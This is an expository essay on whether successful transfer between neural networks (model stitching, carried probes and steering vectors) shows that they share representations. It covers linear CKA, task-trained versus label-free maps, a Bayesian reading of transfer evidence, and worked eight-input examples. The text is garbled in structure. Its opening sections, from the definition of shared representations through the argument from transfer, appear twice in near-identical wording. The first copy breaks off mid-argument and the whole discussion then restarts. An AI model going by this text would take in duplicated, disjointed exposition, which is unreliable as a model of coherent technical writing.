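# Transfer performance as evidence that two models share representations

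## What it means to say that two models share a representation

Two models share a representation when they encode the same inputs internally in the same way, for some stated sense of "the same way". This matters to people who study how networks work because a finding about one network's internals is more useful if it also holds for others. Much of the evidence comes from transfer, in which researchers take something out of one model, use it in a second, and find that it still works. The word "share" has several meanings, and whether successful transfer can substitute for a direct comparison of the two models depends on which one is meant.

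A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces a list of numbers. The next layer turns that list into another list, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the number it holds for a given input is the unit's activation. The whole list is the model's representation of that input at that layer. Large language models have several thousand units per layer and produce a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers studying them have to specify the token as well as the layer.

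To compare two models, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record each model's activations in a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than thirty measures, sets up this table, the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. A given row corresponds to the same input in both matrices, but unit 5 of one model has no necessary connection to unit 5 of the other, and the models may not even have the same number of units.

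### Up to what change?

A claim that two models share a representation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes don't count as differences. If two networks differ only in the order of their units, few people would call their representations different. The usual way to formalize this is to choose a group of transformations and treat two activation matrices as equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Common choices are reorderings, rotations (with reflections), uniform scaling, and invertible linear maps, which may stretch some directions more than others but can't collapse any direction to zero. Looser meanings of "share" use criteria other than a change of coordinates. The meanings below are ordered from strict to loose, with photographs as the inputs.

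| What the models share | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical units | Unit 5 gives the same number in both models for every photograph |
| The same units, reordered | Unit 5 of one model behaves exactly like unit 402 of the other |
| The same layout, up to rotation | No single unit matches, but any two photographs lie equally far apart in both models |
| The same layout, up to an invertible linear map | One model stretches the direction for brightness tenfold, and a linear formula still converts either model's activations into the other's |
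| The same neighbours | The ten photographs nearest to a given tabby cat are the same ten in both models |
| The same readable information | A simple classifier detects "indoors" equally well from either model's activations |
| The same use by later layers | One model's late layers still name the object when they receive the other model's activations through a small map |

Some studies state when two representations count as equivalent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, claims that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Many others don't, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this leaves their claims incomplete. On their account, the chosen equivalence is part of what a study asserts, so two studies with different equivalences can both be right without supporting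 each other. For instance, angles between activations are meaningful if representations are equivalent only up to rotation and uniform scaling, but not if they are equivalent up to any invertible linear map.

The order in the table is only roughly an order of strictness. Yao and colleagues class agreement on nearest neighbours with the properties that survive rotation and uniform scaling but not a general linear map. For example, if three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis tenfold, which is an invertible linear map, makes the third input the nearest instead. Two representations can also agree on nearest neighbours when no linear map relates them exactly. Inputs at positions 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as inputs at 0, 1, 4 and 9, but no linear map carries one set exactly onto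 the other.

Researchers disagree about whether to ignore invertible linear maps when comparing representations. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so suitable weights can undo any such map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that training depends on the scale of different directions, and that networks starting from different random weights end up with activations that are large in similar directions, so scale carries information. They also objected that the criterion can't tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 photographs and 4,000 units, some invertible linear map will carry almost any activation matrix exactly onto any other, including one full of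 random numbers. They concluded that a similarity score should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling.

"The same readable information" is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't specify which predictors do the reading. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) fixes a family of permitted predictors and defines the usable information in a representation as the amount by which the best predictor in that family lowers its prediction loss when it has access to the activations. Two models can therefore appear different under linear predictors but identical under a more flexible family. This meaning is also related to the geometric ones. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), several popular geometric measures amount to the agreement between linear readouts from the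 two models, averaged over many possible decoding targets.

### Representational and functional similarity

Representational similarity is agreement between two activation matrices for the same inputs, measured without a task score. Functional similarity is agreement in what models or their parts do, which researchers judge by outputs or task scores. Whether information can be read from the activations and whether later layers use it are functional questions in this sense, because checking them requires a task.

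Two models can be functionally similar without having similar representations. Suppose one spam filter relies on a message's wording and another on its sender, and they agree on every message in the test set. They are functionally similar on that set, but their representations may have little in common. Klabunde and colleagues note that it is safer to draw conclusions about representations when two models give different outputs, because their representations must then differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. They add that models that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unusual ones.

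A widely used representational statistic is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, after subtracting from every column its own mean. Then

linear CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator takes the dot product of every unit in one model with every unit in the other, squares each one and adds them up. An algebraic identity gives a more useful reading. The same number comes out if one builds, for each model, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs (XX′ and YY′), multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and sums. So linear CKA compares two tables of which inputs resemble which. It needs no matching of units and works for layers of different widths.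 The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

Directions with high variance dominate linear CKA. For example, suppose two models with two units each process four photographs. In both models, the first unit gives +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second unit uses the same values to separate indoors from outdoors in one model and day from night in the other. The three distinctions are uncorrelated across the photographs. The models share one of their two distinctions, and linear CKA is 0.5. Multiplying the cat–dog unit by three in both models raises linear CKA to 0.99, although the models still share only one distinction.

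### The forms of transfer

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained map. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, write the combined network as F(x) = T(S(R(x))), where R is the sender's early part, S the map and T the receiver's late part. R and T stay frozen, and S is usually affine (a linear map plus a constant shift). The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy relative to the receiver's own. The technique goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), who asked in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* whether different representations capture the same information. Stitching tests whether the receiver's later layers can use the sender's representation, which is a different question but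 easy to confuse with theirs.

A researcher can also transfer a single tool from one model to another. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as sentiment from activations. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations, for example by making a chatbot refuse a request. Neither works directly in another model, whose layers have their own width and axes, so this too requires a map between the two activation spaces. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) map a steering vector from source to target, because it is a displacement. A probe takes activations as input, so they use the map from target to source, which in effect converts the target's activations into a form the source's probe can score.

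The remaining form of transfer is to a new task. A researcher trains a new probe on a model's frozen activations, or fine-tunes the model (continues training its weights), and records the accuracy on that task. Each model gets its own classifier, and nothing is transferred from one model to the other. If two models do about equally well, the only evidence that they represent the inputs alike is that their scores are similar.

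### Task-trained and label-free maps

Stitching and tool-carrying both use a map from the sender's activations to the receiver's, and how a researcher fits that map limits what a successful result can show. For a task-trained map, the researcher uses task labels to adjust the map until the combined system scores well. A label-free map is fitted only to reproduce the receiver's activations from the sender's on each input, usually by least squares. Csiszárik and colleagues called these methods task loss matching and direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task loss matching can be very misleading as a measure of similarity.

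For example, suppose the sender's activations encode only whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, while the receiver's also vary with breed, background and lighting. A task-trained map can send every cat to one point that the receiver's late layers classify as "cat", and every dog to another that they classify as "dog", so accuracy may be perfect. A label-free map cannot reproduce the variation within each class, so its reconstruction error will be large. The stitched network might still be accurate, so anyone who uses a label-free map to argue for similarity should report the map's reconstruction error as well as the network's accuracy.

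Between label training and direct matching, there is a third option, which is to train the map so that the stitched network imitates the receiver's output probabilities, without using true labels. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) group this with label training as possibly too forgiving, because both methods optimise only the final output. They consider direct matching possibly too harsh, because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect the receiver's later layers. As evidence, a map trained to imitate outputs belongs with the task-trained maps.

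The choice of inputs can also bias a label-free map towards a task. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that their maps transferred a refusal direction (a steering vector for refusing requests) much better when the fitting data included some harmful and harmless prompts, even though the fit did not use labels for which prompts were harmful.

### The inference from success to sharing

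The argument from transfer, written out, is short:

1. The transfer worked.
2. It would not have worked unless the two models shared their representations.
3. So the two models share their representations.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Reported results usually settle the first premise, once someone has fixed what score counts as working. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, where "shared" is ambiguous and must mean the same thing as it does in the third line. A stitched network may well require that the sender's activations contain what the receiver's late layers use. That supports sharing in the loosest sense in the table, but not a match up to rotation.

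Researchers who use nearly the same technique disagree about what can be concluded from transfer. Armstrong and colleagues treat the transfer of a refusal direction between models as evidence that the models have corresponding refusal mechanisms. Sadeghi and Becker say that transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, "not whether the two representations are identical".

As it stands the second premise is absolute, and I doubt any experiment could establish it in that form.

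## What it means to say that two models share a representation

Two models share a representation when they encode the same inputs internally in the same way, under some stated definition of "the same way". This matters to researchers who study how networks work because a finding about one network's internals is more useful if it also holds for others. Much of the evidence comes from transfer, in which researchers take something from one model, use it in a second, and find that it still works. Whether successful transfer can replace a direct comparison of the two models depends on what "share" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

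A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces a list of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, until the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the number it holds for a given input is the unit's activation. The whole list is the model's representation of that input at that layer. Large language models typically have several thousand units per layer and produce a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers studying them must specify the token as well as the layer.

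To compare two models, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record each model's activations in a table called an activation matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than thirty measures, use one row per input and one column per unit. Each row represents the same input in both matrices, but unit 5 of one model does not necessarily correspond to unit 5 of the other, and the models may have different numbers of units.

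### Up to what change?

A claim that two models share a representation is therefore incomplete until it specifies which differences to ignore. Few people would say that two networks have different representations if they differ only in the order of their units. The usual way to formalize this is to choose a group of transformations and call two activation matrices equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Common choices are reorderings, rotations (with reflections), uniform scaling, and invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions more than others but cannot collapse any. Looser meanings of "share" use criteria other than a change of coordinates. The table lists these meanings from strict to loose, with photographs as the inputs.

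| What the models share | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical units | Unit 5 gives the same number in both models for every photograph |
| The same units, reordered | Unit 5 of one model behaves exactly like unit 402 of the other |
| The same layout, up to rotation | No single unit matches, but any two photographs lie equally far apart in both models |
| The same layout, up to an invertible linear map | One model stretches the direction for brightness tenfold, and a linear formula still converts either model's activations into the other's |
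| The same neighbours | The ten photographs nearest to a given tabby cat are the same ten in both models |
| The same readable information | A simple classifier detects "indoors" equally well from either model's activations |
| The same use by later layers | One model's late layers still name the object when they receive the other model's activations through a small map |

Some claims that two models share a representation specify when two representations count as equivalent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, claims that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Other claims don't specify an equivalence, and Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that this makes them incomplete. On their account, the chosen equivalence is part of what a study asserts, so two studies with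 different equivalences can both be right without supporting each other. For instance, angles between activations are meaningful if equivalent representations can differ only by rotation and uniform scaling, but not if they can differ by any invertible linear map.

The order in the table is only roughly an order of strictness. Yao and colleagues group agreement on nearest neighbours with the properties that survive rotation and uniform scaling but not every linear map. For example, if three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis tenfold, which is an invertible linear map, makes it the third. Two representations can also agree on nearest neighbours without a linear map that carries one exactly onto the other. Inputs at positions 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as inputs at 0, 1, 4 and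 9, but no linear map takes the first set to the second.

Researchers disagree about whether to ignore invertible linear maps. One reason to ignore them is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so suitable weights can undo any such map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) objected on two grounds in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. First, training depends on the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of greatest variation, so scale carries information. Second, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the criterion treats almost all representations as the same. With 1,000 photographs and 4,000 units, some invertible linear map will carry almost any activation matrix exactly onto any other, including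 one full of random numbers. They concluded that a similarity score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not linear maps in general.

"The same readable information" is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't specify which predictors do the reading. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, specify a family of permitted predictors. They define the usable information in a representation as the amount by which access to the activations lowers the best prediction loss that the family can reach. Two models can therefore differ under linear predictors but match under a more flexible family. This meaning is also related to the geometric ones. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), some popular geometric measures amount to the average agreement between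 linear readouts from the two models across many possible readout targets.

### Representational and functional similarity

Representational similarity is agreement between two activation matrices for the same inputs, measured without task scores. Functional similarity is agreement in what models or their parts do, which researchers judge by outputs or task scores. Whether information can be read from a representation and whether later layers use it are functional questions in this sense, because answering them requires a task.

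Two models can be functionally similar without having similar representations. Suppose one spam filter classifies messages by their wording and another by their sender, and they agree on every message in the test set. They are functionally similar on that set, but their representations may have little in common. Klabunde and colleagues note that it is safer to infer different representations from different outputs. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. They add that models that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unusual ones.

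A widely used representational statistic is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, after subtracting from every column its own mean. Then

linear CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator takes the dot product of every unit in one model with every unit in the other, squares each one and adds them up. An algebraic identity gives a more useful reading. The same number comes out if one builds, for each model, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs (XX′ and YY′), multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and sums. So linear CKA compares two tables of which inputs resemble which. It needs no matching of units and works for layers of different widths.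 The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

Directions with high variance dominate the linear CKA score. For example, suppose two models with two units each process four photographs. In both models, the first unit gives +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second unit separates indoors from outdoors in one model and day from night in the other. These three distinctions are uncorrelated across the photographs. The models share one of their two distinctions, and their linear CKA is 0.5. Multiplying the cat–dog unit's output by three in both models raises linear CKA to 0.99, even though the models still share only one distinction.

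### The forms of transfer

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained map. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, write the combined network as F(x) = T(S(R(x))), where R is the sender's early part, S the map and T the receiver's late part. R and T stay frozen, and S is usually affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy relative to the receiver's own. The technique goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, who wanted to know whether different representations capture the same information. A stitched network tests whether the receiver's later layers can use the sender's representation, which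 is a different question but easily confused with theirs.

A researcher can also transfer a single tool, such as a probe or a steering vector, from one model to another. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as sentiment from activations. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations, for example by making a chatbot refuse a request. Neither fits directly into another model, whose layers have their own width and axes, so this too requires a map between the two activation spaces. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses maps in opposite directions for the two tools. A steering vector is a displacement, and the paper sends it through the map from source to target. A probe scores activations, so the paper uses the map from target to source, which in effect brings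 the target's activations into the space where the source's probe can score them.

The remaining form of transfer is to a new task. A researcher trains a new probe on a model's frozen activations, or fine-tunes the model (continues training its weights), and measures accuracy on that task. Each model gets its own classifier, and nothing is transferred from one model to the other, so similar accuracy is not enough to conclude that two models represent the inputs alike.

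### Task-trained and label-free maps

Stitching and tool-carrying both depend on a map, and how a researcher fits the map limits what its success can mean. A task-trained map is adjusted using task labels until the combined system scores well. A label-free map only has to reproduce the receiver's activations from the sender's, input by input, and is usually fitted by least squares. Csiszárik and colleagues call these approaches task loss matching and direct matching. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue that using task loss matching to measure similarity can be very misleading.

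Suppose the sender's activations encode only whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, while the receiver's also vary with breed, background and lighting. A task-trained map can send every cat to one point that the receiver's late layers classify as "cat", and every dog to another, and the stitched network's accuracy may be perfect. A label-free map for the same pair cannot reproduce the variation within each class, so its reconstruction error will be large. Its accuracy might still be high, though, so anyone who uses a label-free map to argue for similarity should report both its reconstruction error and the stitched network's accuracy.

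A middle option is to train the map without true labels, so that the stitched network imitates the receiver's output probabilities. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) suggest that both this method and label training may be too forgiving, because a map can exploit quirks in the models' decision-making to get the outputs right. They suggest that direct matching may be too harsh, because it ignores which directions the receiver's later layers use. A map trained to imitate outputs provides the same kind of evidence as one trained on the task, because training rewards only the final answer.

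The choice of inputs can also make a map favour a task, even when the map is fitted without labels. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that their maps transferred a refusal direction (a steering vector for refusing requests) much better when the fitting data included some harmful and harmless prompts, even though the fitting did not use labels for which prompts were harmful.

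### The inference from success to sharing

The argument from transfer, written out, is short:

1. The transfer worked.
2. It would not have worked unless the two models shared their representations.
3. So the two models share their representations.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Whether the transfer worked is usually a matter of record, once someone has fixed what score counts as working. The argument depends mainly on the "unless" premise, where "shared" is ambiguous but has to mean the same thing as in the conclusion. A stitched network may well require that the sender's activations contain what the receiver's late layers use, but that supports sharing only in the loosest sense in the table, not a match up to rotation.

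Researchers who use nearly the same technique interpret its success differently. Armstrong and colleagues treat the transfer of a refusal direction as evidence that models have corresponding mechanisms for refusal. Sadeghi and Becker hold that transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, "not whether the two representations are identical".

The "unless" premise allows no exceptions, and it is hard to see what experiment could establish that. A weaker premise is enough, namely that transfer succeeds more often between models that share their representations than between models that do not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of success if the models share representations divided by the probability of success if they do not. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the models share representations by this ratio.

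Suppose transfer succeeds 95% of the time between models that share their representations and 90% of the time between models that do not. A success then multiplies the odds that two models share representations by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began at 50% should move to 51%. If the second figure were 5% instead of 90%, a success would multiply the odds by 19, and the same person should move to 95%. Someone who began at 10% would end near 11% in the first case and 68% in the second, even though the experimental result is the same in both. In the first case, even twenty independent successes multiply the odds by just under 3, which is less than a single success does in the second. A failure in the first case is more informative than a success, since it halves the odds.

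We therefore need the success rate without sharing, which researchers can estimate by removing the correspondence and repeating the test. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, did this for a similarity score. Training a language model to match recordings of brain activity raised its linear CKA with those recordings from 0.10 to 0.34, but training on targets whose correspondence to the brain had been destroyed still produced a score of 0.31. A high score there is close to the 95-against-90 case. Armstrong and colleagues ran a control for their refusal direction and got a much better result, with random directions recovering at most 1% of the effect. This is strong evidence that the carried direction has specific content, but the control doesn't measure how often a carried direction would work between two models that encode refusal differently.

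## What successful transfer implies mathematically

An example with eight inputs shows that a transfer score and a similarity score can vary independently. Suppose each input is an object with a label y, a colour c and a shape s, each equal to +1 or −1, and the inputs cover every combination once. Colour and shape then carry no information about the label. Model A has two units that hold the label and the colour, A = (y, c). Model B has two units that hold the label and the shape, B = (y, s). B's label readout is the sign of its first unit.

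The linear map that sends (a₁, a₂) to (a₁, 0) lets B's readout classify A's activations with 100% accuracy. A least-squares fit of B's activations from A's finds the same map without labels, because neither y nor c helps to predict s, and the best guess for s is always 0.

Linear CKA requires centered columns, and every column here already has mean zero. Over the eight inputs, the dot product of an attribute with itself is 8, and the dot product of two different attributes is 0. Y′X therefore has a single non-zero entry, 8, and the numerator is 8² = 64. X′X and Y′Y each have two 8s on the diagonal, so each has norm √(64 + 64) = 8√2. Linear CKA is 64 / (8√2 × 8√2) = 64/128 = 0.5.

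Tripling the second unit in both models gives A = (y, 3c) and B = (y, 3s). The same map still achieves 100% accuracy. The numerator of CKA is still 64, but the diagonals now hold 8 and 72, so each norm is 8√(1 + 81) = 8√82. CKA falls to 64 / (64 × 82) = 1/82, or about 0.012. Multiplying the second units by k instead of 3 gives a CKA of 1/(1 + k⁴), so a suitable k produces any CKA strictly between 0 and 1 while transfer remains perfect.

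Conversely, CKA can be close to 1 when transfer fails. Let A = (y, 10c) and B = (s, 10c), so that the models share only the colour. The only non-zero entry of Y′X is 10 × 10 × 8 = 800, each norm is 8√(1 + 10,000), and CKA is 640,000 / (64 × 10,001), or about 0.9999. But each combination of shape and colour occurs once with y = +1 and once with y = −1, so no function of B's activations, linear or otherwise, can predict the label better than chance.

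| Pair | Sender → receiver | Label accuracy after transfer | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared label | (y, c) → (y, s) | 100% | 0.5 |
| Shared label, second units tripled | (y, 3c) → (y, 3s) | 100% | 0.012 |
| Shared colour | (s, 10c) → (y, 10c) | 50% | 0.9999 |

Transfer performance and CKA do not determine each other. The exception is a CKA of exactly 1, where a rotation and a uniform scaling turn one representation into the other, so every linear readout transfers. This guarantee already fails at 0.9999, because the small remaining difference can include all the information the task depends on.

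### What similarity guarantees about stitching

Similarity does guarantee something about transfer if it takes the right form. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the error of a stitched network under three assumptions: the loss is squared error, the map is linear, and the receiver's late layers have a Lipschitz constant κ, meaning that two activation vectors a distance d apart produce outputs at most κd apart. Let R be the receiver's own error, and let V be the variance in the receiver's activations that the best linear map from the sender leaves unexplained. The stitched network's error is then at most

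R + κ²V + 2κ√(VR) = (√R + κ√V)².

V involves no labels. If a label-free map reconstructs the receiver's activations well enough, stitching has to work, whatever the task.

Insulla and colleagues conclude that representations that are similar under alignment are also similar under stitching, but that the converse need not hold. The converse fails for the shared-label pair, where stitching is perfect but V is 1, the whole variance of the shape unit, and rises to 9 after the tripling.

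"Alignment" has to mean a small V here, though, and a high CKA is not enough. In the shared-colour pair, the map from B to A leaves only 1 part in 101 of A's variance unexplained, but that part is the label. With V = 1, κ = 1 and R = 0, the theorem still holds, but it only bounds the squared error by 1, which is the error a network would get by always answering 0. The usefulness of the bound depends on how large the unexplained part is after the late layers have amplified it, and a normalised score such as CKA doesn't measure that.

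The same paper has a less prominent lemma that I would put first in any discussion of stitching, because it covers a case where the receiver does not matter at all.

Insulla and colleagues show that when the late layers of both networks are linear, as they are for a stitch just before the final layer, the lowest stitching error equals the error of the sender's own best linear readout. This is because a linear map followed by a linear readout is itself a linear readout of the sender. As long as the receiver's readout can produce every output, it makes no difference where the receiver came from or what its early layers compute. A stitch at that point is therefore a probe on the sender, and the label transfers in the eight-input example are all of this kind.

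Stitching is also directional. If the receiver's readout makes the best possible use of its representation and the map is unrestricted, as Almudévar and Ortega assume, perfect stitching means that the receiver's activations contain no information about the label beyond what the sender's contain. The sender's may contain far more information. For example, a layer's input always stitches perfectly into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map. The reverse may fail if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require success in both directions and score a pair by the worse of the two. Passing this test still shows only that the representations agree about one label.

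### How many tasks would be enough

The link between similarity scores and average readout agreement, mentioned earlier, helps show how much one transfer task can establish. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams derive it in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They treat a task as a list of target numbers, one per input. For each model, they fit the best linear readout of the targets, with a penalty on large readouts, and they measure agreement by the dot product of the two models' predictions. They then average this agreement over random tasks whose targets have unit variance and are uncorrelated across inputs.

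Penalising the readout's weights makes the normalised average exactly linear CKA. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs directions in the two models so that their activations correlate as strongly as possible. CCA ignores how much variance a direction has. It gives all three pairs in the table a score of 0.5 because each pair shares one attribute out of two.

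On this account, a transfer experiment tests a single task drawn from the distribution of tasks. The paper also gives a formula for the tasks with the highest and lowest agreement. For the shared-label pair, agreement is highest for the label itself, at 1, and lowest for colour and shape, both at 0. Researchers rarely choose tasks at random, and tend to test the label that both models learned in training, where agreement is most likely.

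Successful transfer on enough tasks would show that a linear map from the sender reproduces the receiver's whole layer. Suppose that layer has d units, none of them a linear combination of the others. If one map reproduces d linearly independent readouts of the layer, it reproduces every unit, because each unit is a linear combination of those readouts. Two tasks are therefore enough for the toy models, while a language model with 4,000 units per layer requires 4,000. Establishing that the map is invertible requires the same number of tasks in the other direction. The readouts' values have to match, not just their signs, so classification accuracy isn't enough.

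Estimating the average takes far fewer tasks, provided they are drawn at random. But a random task in this sense assigns unrelated numbers to similar inputs, which no ordinary benchmark does. Ordinary tasks also overlap. Sentiment, star rating and whether a reviewer would recommend a film could all depend on nearly the same direction, so successful transfer on a hundred such tasks might cover only a few directions. Harvey and colleagues leave open which fixed sets of targets would make sense for comparing networks.

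Testing one detailed task can replace testing many coarse ones. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about a task, they also contain the same information about any coarser task computed from it. Two representations that agree about dog breeds therefore also agree about dogs versus cats, but the reverse doesn't follow. For the shared-label pair, a task that asks for both label and colour would reveal the difference. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, and it covers every task that is a function of the input.

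*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a single distance that limits how much two representations can differ in prediction performance on any regularised linear task. The squared distance in effect adds up the squared gaps between the two models' predictions over a complete set of perpendicular tasks, so no single squared gap can exceed the total.

Harvey and colleagues' formula gives a GULP distance of √2/(1 + λ) for the shared-colour pair, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the readout's weights. With a weak penalty, the distance is close to 1.41 and detects the difference that CKA misses. With λ = 100, it drops to 0.014 because neither model's readout can make much use of a unit as small as the label or the shape. A small distance guarantees similar predictions only for readouts with that penalty, so the guarantee does not cover a stronger probe trained later.

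### The same function with different hidden layers

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that a two-layer linear network can compute a given function in many good ways, so two such networks can both compute it without representing their inputs alike.

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels them. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all the weights that fit the training data optimally, assuming that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They then choose optimal weights for which the hidden activations of the training items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They also reshape the activations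 of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class in the training set.

This freedom undermines label-free maps as evidence about function. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among their optimal solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The success of the prediction depended mostly on whether the source network carried irrelevant features, since a richer source can predict almost anything, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted before a network started moving also soon failed, although the network's outputs on the training data never changed. A probe that fails without a refitted map is therefore weak evidence that anything functional has changed.

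Braun and colleagues then ask what would force the hidden layer to reflect the task. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both can be had with nearly arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If small independent errors disturb both weight matrices, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X here holds the inputs, one per column, and the authors have scaled the noise to simplify the expression. Errors in W₂ do damage in proportion to the hidden activations they multiply, and errors in W₁ do damage in proportion to W₂, so the best networks keep both small. Among networks that fit the data optimally, those that minimise this sum have the same hidden representation up to rotation. In the eight-input example, a linear network trained to output the label would drop colour and shape from its hidden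 layer, because they enlarge the activations without helping. A and B would each hold only y, and their CKA would be 1.

The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the digit-classification networks. Versions padded with superfluous or rescaled units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals did. Duplicating units did less harm because the duplicates' errors partly average out. Even in the linear case, which representation is the unique solution depends on the pressure applied. Minimising the size of the weights also fixes the representation up to rotation, but to a different one unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

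Training methods often favour small weights, explicitly or implicitly, so real networks probably share more than the elephants suggest. This gives the "unless" premise some support, but it depends on how the networks were trained, so it would have to be argued for each pair.

### When nearly equal outputs are enough

Accuracy is a coarse measure of function, and a full set of output probabilities is a much finer one. For the last hidden layer, exact agreement in probabilities does settle the matter. Many classifiers and language models give output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden representation of input x and g(y) is a vector of weights for that output. Comparing an output y with a fixed output y₀ gives

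log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side depends only on the model's probabilities. If the representation has m units and there are m outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, these equations give f(x) as a linear function of their left sides. A second model with the same probabilities has the same left sides, so an invertible linear map must relate the two representations. The theorem requires equal probabilities for every input and output, the same number of units in both models, and "diversity", meaning that the representations and the output vectors each span the whole space. It does not cover earlier layers.

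Two separately trained models never agree exactly, and approximate agreement implies much less about their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measure agreement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations.

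The construction places inputs in clusters, one per answer, and rearranges the clusters in the second model along with the matching output vectors. Both models still give the highest probability to the same answer for every input, but they give the other answers different probabilities because each cluster has different neighbours. Lengthening the output vectors pushes the probabilities of those other answers towards zero in both models, so the differences contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence. In a simulation, this lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

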